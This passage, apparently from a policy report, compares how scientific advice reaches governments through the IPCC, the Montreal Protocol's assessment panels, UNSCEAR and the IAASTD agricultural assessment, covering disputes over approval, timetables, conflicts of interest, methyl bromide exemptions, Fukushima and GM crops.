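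Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx, who had run its support unit, compared scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators. They conceded that facts and values are hard to separate in this field but argued that the approval process was still worth having. Their comparison is difficult to apply to the Berlin meeting, where governments removed part of the scientists' draft summary.

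Dubash and his colleagues explain the quarrel better, because no grouping of countries is neutral. But that doesn't justify deletion, since a summary with three charts, by income, by person and by cumulative emissions, would have given readers more information than one with none. The IPCC kept line-by-line approval unchanged, but its next mitigation summary, in 2022, came close to this. It showed yearly emissions by region rather than by income, along with each region's share of emissions since 1850, its emissions per person and the emissions from producing what it consumes.

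### The timetable of the seventh assessment

The latest dispute concerns publication dates. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, a guide for the climate news site Carbon Brief, traces it to January 2024, when governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029 but set no dates for the three working group reports that precede it. Robert Vautard, the French co-chair of Working Group I, told Reuters that plenaries normally settle such dates in "a matter of minutes" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). Governments failed again to agree on the dates in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok, and for a sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

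The dates matter because of the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that countries use to prepare their next national targets. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028. Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that delegates in Addis Ababa reduced seven proposals to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
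|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical science report would be ready for the stocktake under every option, so the dispute is over the other two reports. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing both in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Kenya and China have also asked for more time. The European Union, many small island states and the group of least developed countries are on the other side. In October, ministers from 35 countries signed a letter, quoted in ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026), blaming "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing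 greenhouse gases".

The argument for a slower schedule is that a faster one excludes people. IPCC authors are unpaid, researchers in poorer countries take longer to get their work published, and a small ministry can't review two long drafts at once while it prepares for UN negotiations. The mitigation report of the sixth assessment appeared more than four and a half years after governments approved its outline. Option 1 would allow about three years and seven months. The pandemic lengthened the earlier cycle, but the new schedule would still be tighter. India and Russia add that tying reports to the stocktake makes the IPCC serve one political process. India also points out that the stocktake's technical phase, in which experts review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Even the fastest schedule still under consideration would give those experts only the physical science report, though ministers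 would have all three reports by the final conference.

Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, called the appeal for more time a "stalling tactic" by some countries. Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that it was a "deliberate misrepresentation" to present the dispute as a confrontation with oil producers. Motives are hard to establish from outside, but whatever they were, opposition from the least developed countries weakens the argument that a delay would help include developing countries. They have the fewest scientists and officials to spare, yet they protested against the delay. Zambia said in Addis Ababa that the reports could be ready for the stocktake without shutting out developing countries if the IPCC avoided overlapping reviews and gave more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions.

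Distrust has spread to business that used to be routine. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that governments at the Bangkok session in March 2026 could not approve the minutes of three earlier meetings. Germany and France wanted the minutes to name who had said what. Saudi Arabia objected even to counting how many countries had supported a position, and India agreed that numbers were irrelevant in a body that decides by consensus. Saudi Arabia also demanded that Working Group I delete an annex on a climate tipping points workshop from its progress report. The chair, Jim Skea, refused because governments were not being asked to approve the annex.

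### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the IPCC among the bodies outside the UN, although two UN agencies founded it. The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the WMO, "with or without a formal announcement". A country can leave by staying away, as the United States had been doing for almost a year. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, the administration kept its officials from the Hangzhou session in early 2025, the first plenary the country had missed since 1988. NASA ended its contract to run the support unit of Working Group III and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Katherine Calvin, the group's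 American co-chair.

Scientists at American institutions have stayed, and Carbon Brief counted 55 of them among the authors of the three reports. Universities and other organisations nominated them in place of the government, and charities are paying for some of their travel. The government's money is harder to replace. Over the IPCC's history the United States has given about $67 million, around 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct donor, the EU. When the first Trump administration cut its contribution in 2017, other countries made up some of the difference. This time the Trust Fund was already shrinking, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in March that on current trends it would run out by 2028.

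Because governments could not agree on dates, they could not agree on a budget either. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session before either was settled. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* reports that the dispute continued at the UN climate conference in Antalya in November. The IPCC session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), governments approved a budget for 2027 and postponed the timetable decision to the next meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Vautard called that announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

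Skea had warned in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose the dates before the end of 2026. Under a consensus rule, a minority that prefers delay can get it without persuading the other governments. If Skea was right, the postponement has probably settled the date in favour of those who wanted 2029, although no plenary agreed to it.

### Does consensus make the IPCC understate the danger?

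*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, compared earlier projections with what had happened since and found that on several measures, including sea level, scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much. The paper attributed this mainly to scientists themselves, who prize restraint and fear the label "alarmist", so they lean towards the less dramatic estimate when they are unsure. Brysse and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama". The IPCC's procedure might also be expected to favour the mildest statement everyone can accept, because hundreds of authors and then 195 governments must agree.

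Sea level is the best evidence for the charge. Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave found in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012) that the seas had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2 millimetres a year for the period. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but that range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the ocean, because the report's authors did not think they could quantify it. Faster ice flow can only raise the sea, so the omission could only make the projection too low, yet many readers took 59 centimetres for the worst case.

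*Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (2025), by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues, compares the projections in the IPCC's second assessment with the observed rise. The middle projection was a rise of about 8 centimetres over the next thirty years, and the seas rose about 9. But the assessment underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have offset part of that error.

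The charge mostly fails on temperature. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), tested 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the IPCC's first four assessments. Ten matched the warming that followed. A projection can be wrong because the model is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed, so they also corrected for emissions and other outside influences. Fourteen of the 17 then matched. The IPCC's 1990 projection was too *high*, largely because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the IPCC had assumed.

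The IPCC's temperature projections did better than its sea level projections, and the state of the evidence is a likelier explanation than consensus alone, since both were made under similar consensus rules. Many models and long records agree on global temperature, so caution could do little to distort the answer. For ice sheets, authors had few models and little agreement, so the cautious choice was to leave the number out.

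Bremer and Wagner heard something similar from IPCC authors, and call it "epistemic conservatism". Their interviewees said that individual climate models include recent extremes within their range, but that a summary of many models cuts off the tails. Bremer and Wagner add that caution about findings can encourage reckless policy, because a small chance of disaster may be a good reason to act.

The IPCC has since changed how it reports unlikely, extreme outcomes. Its 2021 summary gave a likely range for sea level rise of 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of uncertainty about the ice sheets. Governments approved the summary line by line, including that sentence, so the procedure does not prevent authors from reporting an unlikely disaster.

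### The opposite charge

Roger Pielke Jr. has criticized the IPCC's reports as well as a speech and a press release in which he saw advocacy by its leaders. *Has the IPCC Outlived its Usefulness?* criticizes the 2023 synthesis report. Pielke objected to its message that urgent action can secure a "liveable future", a phrase the IPCC never defined. He also thought the IPCC gave too much weight to scenarios in which emissions soar through the century, which he considers increasingly implausible. He had reviewed 54 studies of economic losses from extreme weather, and he says the IPCC ignored all but the one that attributed losses to greenhouse gases.

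The "liveable future" line that Pielke calls the report's top conclusion was the headline of the press release, though the summary uses similar language. His criticism of the scenarios is stronger. Tol (2022) supports it in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, noting that the highest-emission scenarios assume a large return to coal, perhaps even mining in Antarctica, while wind, solar and batteries have been getting cheaper. Authors who call such a future "business as usual" are exaggerating.

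Pielke quotes an IPCC footnote saying that very high emissions have become less likely "but cannot be ruled out", and compares that to an alien invasion. But the IPCC adds in the same footnote that warming above 4°C could also result from lower emissions, if the climate or the carbon cycle proves more sensitive than the best estimate. A high scenario can therefore still be useful for studying a very warm world. That does not justify treating such a world as the expected one, and the 2021 report described the likelihood of very high emissions as low.

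Pielke is right that deaths from weather disasters have fallen sharply and that losses have shrunk relative to the size of the economy. But people have built better defences and warning systems, so both could fall even if the weather were getting worse. The IPCC would have served readers better by setting out the studies and explaining this.

Both charges can be correct about different parts of the same report. Its authors may be too cautious about how ice sheets respond to a given amount of warming, and too willing to illustrate impacts with an unlikely amount of warming. Whether the IPCC exaggerates therefore depends on which quantity is in question, and on whether the doubt is about physics or about what people will do.

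### Insiders' doubts, and governments as judges of their own policies

Bremer and Wagner began their interviews after the sixth assessment. By then, three of its authors or their close colleagues, Glavovic, Smith and White, had publicly declared the bargain between climate science and society broken. In *The tragedy of climate change science* (2022), they argued that governments had ignored the evidence so consistently that producing more of it was futile. Bremer and Wagner's interviewees did not go that far, but the two researchers describe an "identity crisis". Some interviewees thought Working Group I had largely finished its job, because the basic findings of 1990 still stand and each new report mostly refines them. Others replied that the refinements matter, and that studies linking particular heatwaves or droughts to climate change are a real advance.

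The IPCC authors interviewed credited the rule against policy prescription with giving the panel its legitimacy, but they also found it frustrating. Early on, scientists could believe that clear evidence would lead governments to act. After thirty-five years of rising emissions, some want permission to say what governments should do. Several dated the change to the period from 2015 to 2018, when the Paris targets and the idea of a carbon budget, a fixed total of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit, turned the findings into something like a countdown.

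They also complained that the three working groups had become isolated from one another. One group would adopt a concept that another rejected, or the groups would divide the globe into different regions, so readers could not compare their results. The sample is too small to show how widely authors hold these views, but it is good evidence that experienced contributors disagree about the IPCC's current purpose.

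Richard Tol, a Dutch economist at the University of Sussex, thinks the trouble comes from having government officials approve the reports. When the IPCC began, there were no climate policies to study, so its authors assessed proposals (*ex ante* evaluation) rather than the effects of past policies (*ex post* evaluation). Tol argues that officials will tolerate a warning that their plans are too weak, because plans can always change. They are much less willing to approve a finding that a past policy failed, wasted money or made things worse. A global failure is easier to accept because each government can blame the others, whereas a study of one country's subsidy makes it clear which government is responsible.

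In 1995 an IPCC chapter on the social costs of climate change valued lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, so richer people's lives appeared to be worth more. India and other poorer countries protested, and governments disowned the chapter in the Summary for Policymakers. In 2014 the draft mitigation summary included a short account of research on why countries struggle to agree on binding emission targets, which negotiators had sought for two decades. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who helped lead that work, wrote that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the section. Later that year negotiators gave up on binding targets.

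Tol's other two cases concern the high-emission scenarios and the neglect of research on existing policies. For the second, he compared 24 models in the IPCC's database with five statistical studies of real carbon prices. Three of the five studies found that a price of one dollar per tonne cut emissions by around 0.12%. Twenty-one of the 24 models predicted a larger effect. If those studies are right, the IPCC has told governments that cutting emissions is cheaper than it really is.

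The evidence is more mixed than Tol's selection suggests, and he acknowledges part of the problem. Five studies are few, and two of them found larger effects. The IPCC's 2022 report reviewed evaluations of carbon pricing and concluded that most schemes had reduced emissions. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) later pooled such evaluations and found that at least 17 of 21 schemes had clearly reduced emissions. This counters the claim that the policies failed, but doesn't address whether models underestimated their cost. Tol also has a stake in the argument. He co-wrote the disputed chapter of 1995, and in 2014 he withdrew from the team drafting the summary on impacts because he found it alarmist. Still, the account of 2014 does not depend on him, and his distinction between plans and past performance fits it well.

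To remedy this, he would give each government's seat to a body closer to research, such as a science ministry, a funding agency or a national academy. He would also let the synthesis report assess studies that weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the damage avoided, which no working group covers. He rejects a purely academic IPCC because governments would feel free to ignore it. He considers their support "won". That was easier to believe in 2022, before six failed attempts to set a timetable and the departure of the largest donor.

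## The ozone panels and the UN radiation committee: assessment without line-by-line approval

Delegates must agree on every sentence of the IPCC's summaries, but governments also take scientific advice from bodies whose wording they never negotiate. Expert panels have advised the countries in the ozone treaty since 1989, and a UN committee has advised on radiation since 1955.

### The ozone treaty's review clause

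In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. That ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs. The negotiators knew that this might be too little and that it might be easier than industry claimed, so they required in the treaty that the controls be reviewed.

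Article 6, quoted in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, requires the parties (the countries that have joined) to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". At least a year before each reassessment, they convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. Governments can act on the results quickly because a decision to tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty takes effect without ratification. Each country has to ratify an amendment only when a new chemical is added.

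Three panels do this work. The Scientific Assessment Panel, to which hundreds of atmospheric scientists contribute, reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, made up mostly of specialists in how light affects living things and chemicals, studies the harm that extra ultraviolet radiation does to people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines how industries could manage without the chemicals and at what cost. It has about 20 members and five standing committees of roughly the same size, covering foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, medical and chemical uses, and methyl bromide, a pesticide.

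Governments appoint the technology panel's members, for up to four years at a time, and decide what to ask them. Under the terms of reference in *Decision XXIV/8*, which the parties adopted in 2012, members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or employers. People who currently represent a government in the treaty's meetings may not join. Members agree on their reports by consensus and must record minority views. Before sending a committee's report to governments, the panel can make only editorial or factual corrections, and only if that committee's co-chairs agree. The scientific panel has no government approval session either. Its authors and outside reviewers settle the executive summary at a meeting of scientists.

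The *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* praises advice that reaches governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". But the technology panel gets this freedom partly by working in private. It admits no observers and shows its drafts only to people it chooses, whereas the IPCC publishes its drafts and reviewers' comments once a report is finished. The public can write to the panel's co-chairs about a report, and they must answer.

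### Engineers from the industries concerned

Before the treaty, studies of how far industry could reduce CFCs were discouraging. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its use by at most 25% at any price. A National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, explains in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) that the people who knew what was possible worked for companies that had no interest in helping regulators, while those who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to contradict them.

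The technology panel's organisers, who set it up in haste in late 1988, recruited most participants from firms that used CFCs. The participants worked in separate groups on refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. The organisers at first excluded the firms that *made* CFCs, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction, but admitted them in 1990. Much of the expertise on AI is likewise inside the firms that governments might regulate.

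Solvents show why this kind of knowledge mattered. A university chemist can test whether a new liquid removes grease, but an engineer who runs a circuit-board factory also knows whether it will damage the components, how long the boards will take to dry and what it will cost to refit the production line. Four such engineers from different firms can compare what they have each tried and find out in an afternoon which attempts failed and why.

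Companies had good reasons to send people to the working groups. The treaty already required a 50% cut in CFCs and governments were discussing further cuts, so firms that depended on CFCs needed replacements. Parson reports that the groups had more problem-solving capacity than even the largest firms, and protection from the antitrust laws that restrict cooperation between competitors. Participants also learned where the market was heading, and many urged others in their industry to switch. An assessment of solvents can therefore speed up their replacement, unlike an assessment of climate sensitivity, which can't change how clouds behave.

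To limit bias, the organisers chose people with conflicting interests, including sellers of rival substitutes and users who would bear the cost of a rushed change. All of them knew enough to challenge an exaggerated claim. Parson says the panel often found that reductions could be larger and faster than people had thought, and that these judgements usually proved accurate or a little cautious.

Use of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by 95% by 2002. The IPCC's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* cites several evaluations that found the phase-out faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected. The reduction has now reached 99.5%, and the ozone layer is on course to recover, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

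It is hard to say how much of this the panel achieved, because it started work just after the law began to constrain firms. Parson himself thinks firms took part because they needed to comply. When participants believed they could block further controls, he writes, the assessments attracted little serious effort and produced weak reports. The sociologist Brian Gareau gives the panel less credit in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010), arguing that the chemical industry accepted the treaty only once it expected to have profitable alternatives, and that the treaty was a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. On either account, the panel accelerated a change that companies already had reason to make.

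Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had asked the technology panel as early as 1992 to report on how much the alternatives would warm the climate, so they were aware of the risk. But the treaty did not control HFCs until they adopted an amendment in Kigali in 2016.

### The dispute over methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide to fumigate soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It also depletes ozone, and governments brought it under the treaty in 1992. The committee that assessed it had 65 members, including manufacturers of the pesticide who, Gareau reports, had no plans to sell a replacement. They and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed. The committee's 1994 report instead found alternatives for more than 90% of use, and the manufacturers attacked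 it. A year later most members thought that a 50% cut in production by 2001 was feasible, while some dissenters thought production could be eliminated and others thought it could be cut by only a few per cent.

Jonathan Banks, the committee's co-chair, blamed the producers' different incentives. CFC producers could sell substitutes, but methyl bromide producers had none to sell and so had no business interest in finding any. The committee's leaders said they met the obstruction they had once feared from CFC producers, who had never caused it after they were admitted.

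In 1997 governments set deadlines for ending most uses of methyl bromide, 2005 for rich countries and 2015 for developing ones, with exemptions for "critical" uses. The test for an exemption was looser than the one for CFCs, which required that a use be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. A government had to determine that going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Each government judged for itself whether there would be a disruption. The committee then had to assess feasibility, although governments had not defined "economically feasible".

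The United States asked for so much that the parties failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003. Gareau quotes an American delegate's warning that refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition" at home on which US cooperation depended. The parties met again in Montreal in March 2004 for the treaty's first extraordinary meeting. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004), they approved 13,256 tonnes for 11 countries for 2005, when use was due to end. They allowed the United States to produce or import 7,659 tonnes, and the other ten a combined 4,494. Countries whose exemptions exceeded these limits had to take the rest from stockpiles.

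The parties adopted the tonnages that the committee had recommended, with a change for Spain, so Gareau is only partly right that the wording of the exemption let the United States use its own studies to override the committee. The committee had been too deferential. Banks told the meeting that when members could not verify a government's information, they gave it the "benefit of the doubt". At the same meeting the California Strawberry Commission, a growers' body, asked for a change to its proposed exemption. The committee seemed to agree, but after the European Community objected, the committee said that delegates had misunderstood it.

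Gareau's criticism of the exemption test itself is more convincing. Almost any pesticide ban will disrupt the market for somebody, and estimates of the disruption depended heavily on who made them. Economists funded by the strawberry commission predicted that some American growers would lose market share. A study by the economist Catherine Norman found that growers would end up bearing only a fraction of the costs in the American application.

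Later in 2004 the parties changed the committee's procedures in their *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. The applicant kept the burden of proof, and the committee had to mark an application "unable to assess" if essential information was missing. It also had to explain any cut it recommended and any difference in how it treated similar applications. Governments took the power to approve the committee's standard assumptions every year, and its table of the conditions in which alternatives work. The United States and several other countries had already urged the committee not to apply standards that the parties had not approved.

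Governments therefore still did not edit the committee's findings, but they now approved the criteria it used to reach them. This makes sense where the findings determine how much of a chemical each country's farmers may have, since applicants should know the rules in advance. However, it also lets a government oppose an inconvenient assumption before the committee can apply it.

Exemptions eventually shrank. The American share of those remaining rose above 90% by 2009, but American growers had their last critical-use exemptions in 2016. In a 2024 decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties noted "significant reductions" in applications and described the committee's reports as "science-based, independent and robust".

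### Rules on interests

Because the technology panel relies on company employees, its rules cannot disqualify people for working in an affected industry. Members must instead disclose such jobs every year, along with shareholdings, patents, consulting, research grants and advice to governments on the treaty, and report any changes within 30 days. They must also say who pays for their participation. This matters because, according to the Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), experts from richer countries find their own funding, normally from the governments, organisations or companies that employ them.

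The panel defines a conflict of interest much as the IPCC does. The definition includes interests that would only appear to a reasonable person to be a conflict, and it excludes strong opinions. A member can withhold information to protect a commercial secret but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. An engineer whose employer keeps its formulas secret can therefore serve without revealing them, but she cannot help judge a rival's product.

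A member with a conflict may have to withdraw from both the discussion and the decision, or only from the decision. Members who withdraw can still answer questions, so their colleagues can use what they know. The rules are weaker when a member of the main panel denies having a conflict, because the other members can exclude that person from a topic only by a three-quarters majority. The treaty's senior diplomats can advise and an outside mediator can help, but neither can impose a decision.

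### The UN radiation committee

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. Alarm about fallout grew, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The United States and Britain planned to keep testing, and a scientific committee appealed to them as a way to answer public concern without a ban. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR).

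The General Assembly chooses the committee's member countries, and each one names a scientist to represent it, usually with a few advisers. The committee began with 15 countries and now has 31. A small secretariat in Vienna organises the work, and the scientists agree the final text among themselves at an annual session. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) compares the committee with the IPCC and describes a lighter role for governments, which supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts but do not approve them.

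This arrangement keeps diplomats from negotiating the text. The members argue about doses and cancer rates rather than treaty language, and nobody outside the committee can delete a paragraph. But the science is not fully separate from governments, because countries that name their own representatives can choose people from their nuclear research institutes or radiation protection agencies, and many do.

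UNSCEAR sends its reports directly to the General Assembly, which acknowledges them in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues think these resolutions reinforce the reports' legitimacy. The Assembly can welcome a report without agreeing on its wording. Safety rules come from other bodies, which draw on UNSCEAR's findings. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommends dose limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards.

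The committee still had difficulty separating science from policy in its first report, in 1958. The Soviet Union wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests, and most members refused. But they wrote that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, which any reader could take as an argument for a ban.

### Fukushima and the committee's critics

In March 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. More than 80 scientists worked on the committee's first assessment of the accident, which it published in April 2014. They estimated the doses people had received and expected no "discernible" increase in radiation-related disease among the public.

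"Discernible" has a statistical meaning here. Suppose 100,000 people each receive an extra dose of 10 millisieverts, roughly what the average person receives from natural sources in four years. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as is usually assumed, about 50 of them might develop a fatal cancer as a result. But roughly 35,000 of the 100,000 would develop cancer at some point anyway, and that number varies by chance by far more than 50. A survey could not detect the extra cases, even if they were all real.

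Many readers took "no discernible increase" to mean "no increase". In 2014, national branches of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a medical group that also opposes nuclear power, published a critique along these lines. They wanted the committee to give the number of extra cancers that its own dose estimates implied. They also objected that it had relied on data from the Japanese authorities and the plant's operator, and had used a low estimate of how much radioactive material escaped.

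The objection about wording is fair, since readers deserve to know that harm can occur even when it can't be detected. The complaint about data is harder to judge. Any assessment has to use the measurements that exist, and after a nuclear accident the government and the operator make most of them. The committee could compare these with independent measurements but could not later sample iodine that had decayed within weeks.

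The sharpest disagreement was about thyroid cancer, which had risen greatly among children after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Fukushima prefecture examined the thyroids of about 300,000 young people by ultrasound and found more than 100 confirmed or suspected cancers. Toshihide Tsuda, an epidemiologist at Okayama University, and his colleagues calculated that the rate was around 30 times the national one and argued that screening could not explain all of the difference. Other epidemiologists replied that the national rate is based mostly on cancers that patients or doctors have noticed, while ultrasound also finds small tumours that might never cause symptoms.

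UNSCEAR agreed with Tsuda's critics. Its second full assessment, published in March 2021, used more measurements and better models, and its dose estimates were mostly similar to or lower than the earlier ones. It attributed the cancers to highly sensitive screening. The evidence favours that view. Children's thyroid doses were far lower than after Chernobyl, and the early cases were mostly in teenagers, whereas the youngest children are the most sensitive to radiation. In South Korea, the thyroid cancer rate rose about fifteenfold after ultrasound screening of adults became common, with no matching rise in deaths. This evidence doesn't rule out a few extra cases from radiation.

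Government approval would not have helped UNSCEAR with these critics, who already distrusted governments. Line-by-line approval makes it harder for states to disown a finding, but it would do little to reassure a parent in Fukushima who suspects that the state is hiding something. Independent measurements and published data would reassure her more.

### What made approval unnecessary

Pouget and colleagues give three reasons why UNSCEAR can manage without closer government involvement. Radiation science changes relatively slowly, the committee does not deal with safety standards or the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and it has only 31 member countries. A small membership makes it easier for scientists to agree, but it leaves most of the world's governments without a seat. The Assembly's resolutions give those governments a formal role without letting them negotiate the findings.

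The ozone panels could probably work without line-by-line approval because their question was narrow. The ozone treaty's members had already agreed to eliminate or reduce a list of chemicals, so they asked the technology panel how fast industry could do so rather than whether it should. Slow-moving science and a small membership can't explain it, since the technologies that the panel assessed were changing by the month and almost every country has joined the treaty.

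The ozone treaty also gives governments another place to bargain. Delegates who dislike a finding can oppose a tighter limit at the next meeting of the parties, so they have less reason to fight over the finding's wording. IPCC delegates negotiate climate targets in a separate UN process, where an approved sentence can strengthen or weaken their position for years. The methyl bromide dispute fits this explanation, because governments insisted on approving the assumptions behind the committee's conclusions once those conclusions came close to deciding how many tonnes each country could have.

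## The agricultural technology assessment and IPBES: two bodies modelled on the IPCC

In 2002 the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) proposed a procedure close to the IPCC's for assessing how the world produces its food, a far broader subject than the ozone panels' short list of chemicals. The resulting International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) reported in April 2008 and then closed. In 2012 governments founded IPBES, a biodiversity platform that also borrowed heavily from the IPCC and is still at work. Robert Watson, a British-born chemist who chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002, directed the IAASTD and chaired IPBES from 2016 to 2019, so inexperienced leadership can't explain why one closed and the other continued.

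### A bureau shared with companies and campaigners

The agricultural assessment grew out of World Bank discussions with companies and campaign groups about genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2003 a steering committee held eleven consultations with more than 800 people and broadened the question to how agricultural knowledge and technology could reduce hunger and poverty and improve rural life and health without damaging the environment or widening inequality. The seven sponsors were the FAO, the World Bank, the Global Environment Facility, the World Health Organization, UNESCO, and the UN's environment and development programmes.

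IAASTD's global summary, *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009), describes the structure as a hybrid of the IPCC and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large non-governmental study of the world's ecosystems completed in 2005. The organisers copied the IPCC's plenary of governments, mostly unpaid expert authors, two rounds of review and line-by-line approval. They modelled the 60-member bureau on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, with 30 members from governments and 30 from elsewhere: eight from international institutions, six each from companies, farmers' groups and campaign groups, and four from consumer groups. Its members included Greenpeace and Syngenta, a maker of pesticides and GM seeds.

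This bureau chose about 400 authors, nominated by governments and the other groups, to write a global report and five regional ones. The organisers posted the drafts on a public website where anyone could comment, whereas the IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until a report is finished.

The first serious dispute was over scenarios of the future. Watson had wanted scenarios like those in the Millennium Assessment, and economists from the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington proposed to run four of them through a computer model of farm production and trade. For *Global Engagements with Global Assessments*, Scoones (2008) interviewed about 30 participants, many of whom thought the model had narrowed the question before the discussion began. African authors told him that few of them had the expertise to join the scenario group, which "was run by the Washington group".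 Campaigners objected that the model's economic assumptions left little room for the kinds of farming they favoured. The modellers replied that only well-tested models could give the work authority. The bureau eventually dropped the scenarios chapter and settled for a simpler set of projections.

### The dispute over GM crops

Campaign groups joined the assessment suspecting that it would be a front for promoting GM crops. Their suspicion was reasonable, because at the first African consultation, in Nairobi in 2003, Scoones found an industry-funded biotechnology lobby group among the participants and apparently no campaign groups. By 2007, however, the companies felt cheated.

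The drafts were cautious about GM crops. The synthesis report, which combined the global and regional findings, noted yield gains of 10 to 33% in some places and declines in others. It favoured choosing technologies to address problems that local people had identified, rather than starting with a technology. A draft of the African summary warned that company patents could restrict poor farmers and scientists in a region where most food crops grow from seed that farmers have saved.

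In late 2007 Syngenta's representative left the bureau, and Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, stopped funding the work. Deborah Keith, the Syngenta scientist, explained in *New Scientist* that the draft ignored the benefits of existing technologies and did not subject organic farming to the same scrutiny. She complained that "social science seems to have taken the place of scientific analysis".

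Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the summaries. Fifty-eight approved the global one, but Australia, Canada and the United States withheld full approval. The United States had "substantive concerns" about every report and thought two findings on new technologies lacked balance. Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis" of several claims, and Australia could not agree with all of them. All three called the report a useful or valuable contribution, so *Food Fight*, Lucie Edwards's 2012 study of the episode, goes too far when it speaks of key governments repudiating it. Still, because the United States would not endorse the summary, it had much less authority than the IPCC's summaries do.

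Countries other than the three dissenters also objected. In IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*, the annex to the synthesis report's summary, China joins the United States in calling one entire section neither balanced nor comprehensive, although China approved the global summary. World trade talks were under way at the time, and twelve countries, including Brazil, Cuba and Uruguay as well as the three dissenters, insisted that certain paragraphs must have no bearing on their position in international negotiations. Five countries, among them Brazil, Ethiopia and Uganda, complained that the summary had left out two charts, one of which showed the poorest countries losing income under every version of a trade deal the modellers tried. The charts in the IPCC's Berlin dispute of 2014 also bore on negotiations elsewhere, but in that case developing countries wanted them taken out.

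### Biased authors, or a question of values?

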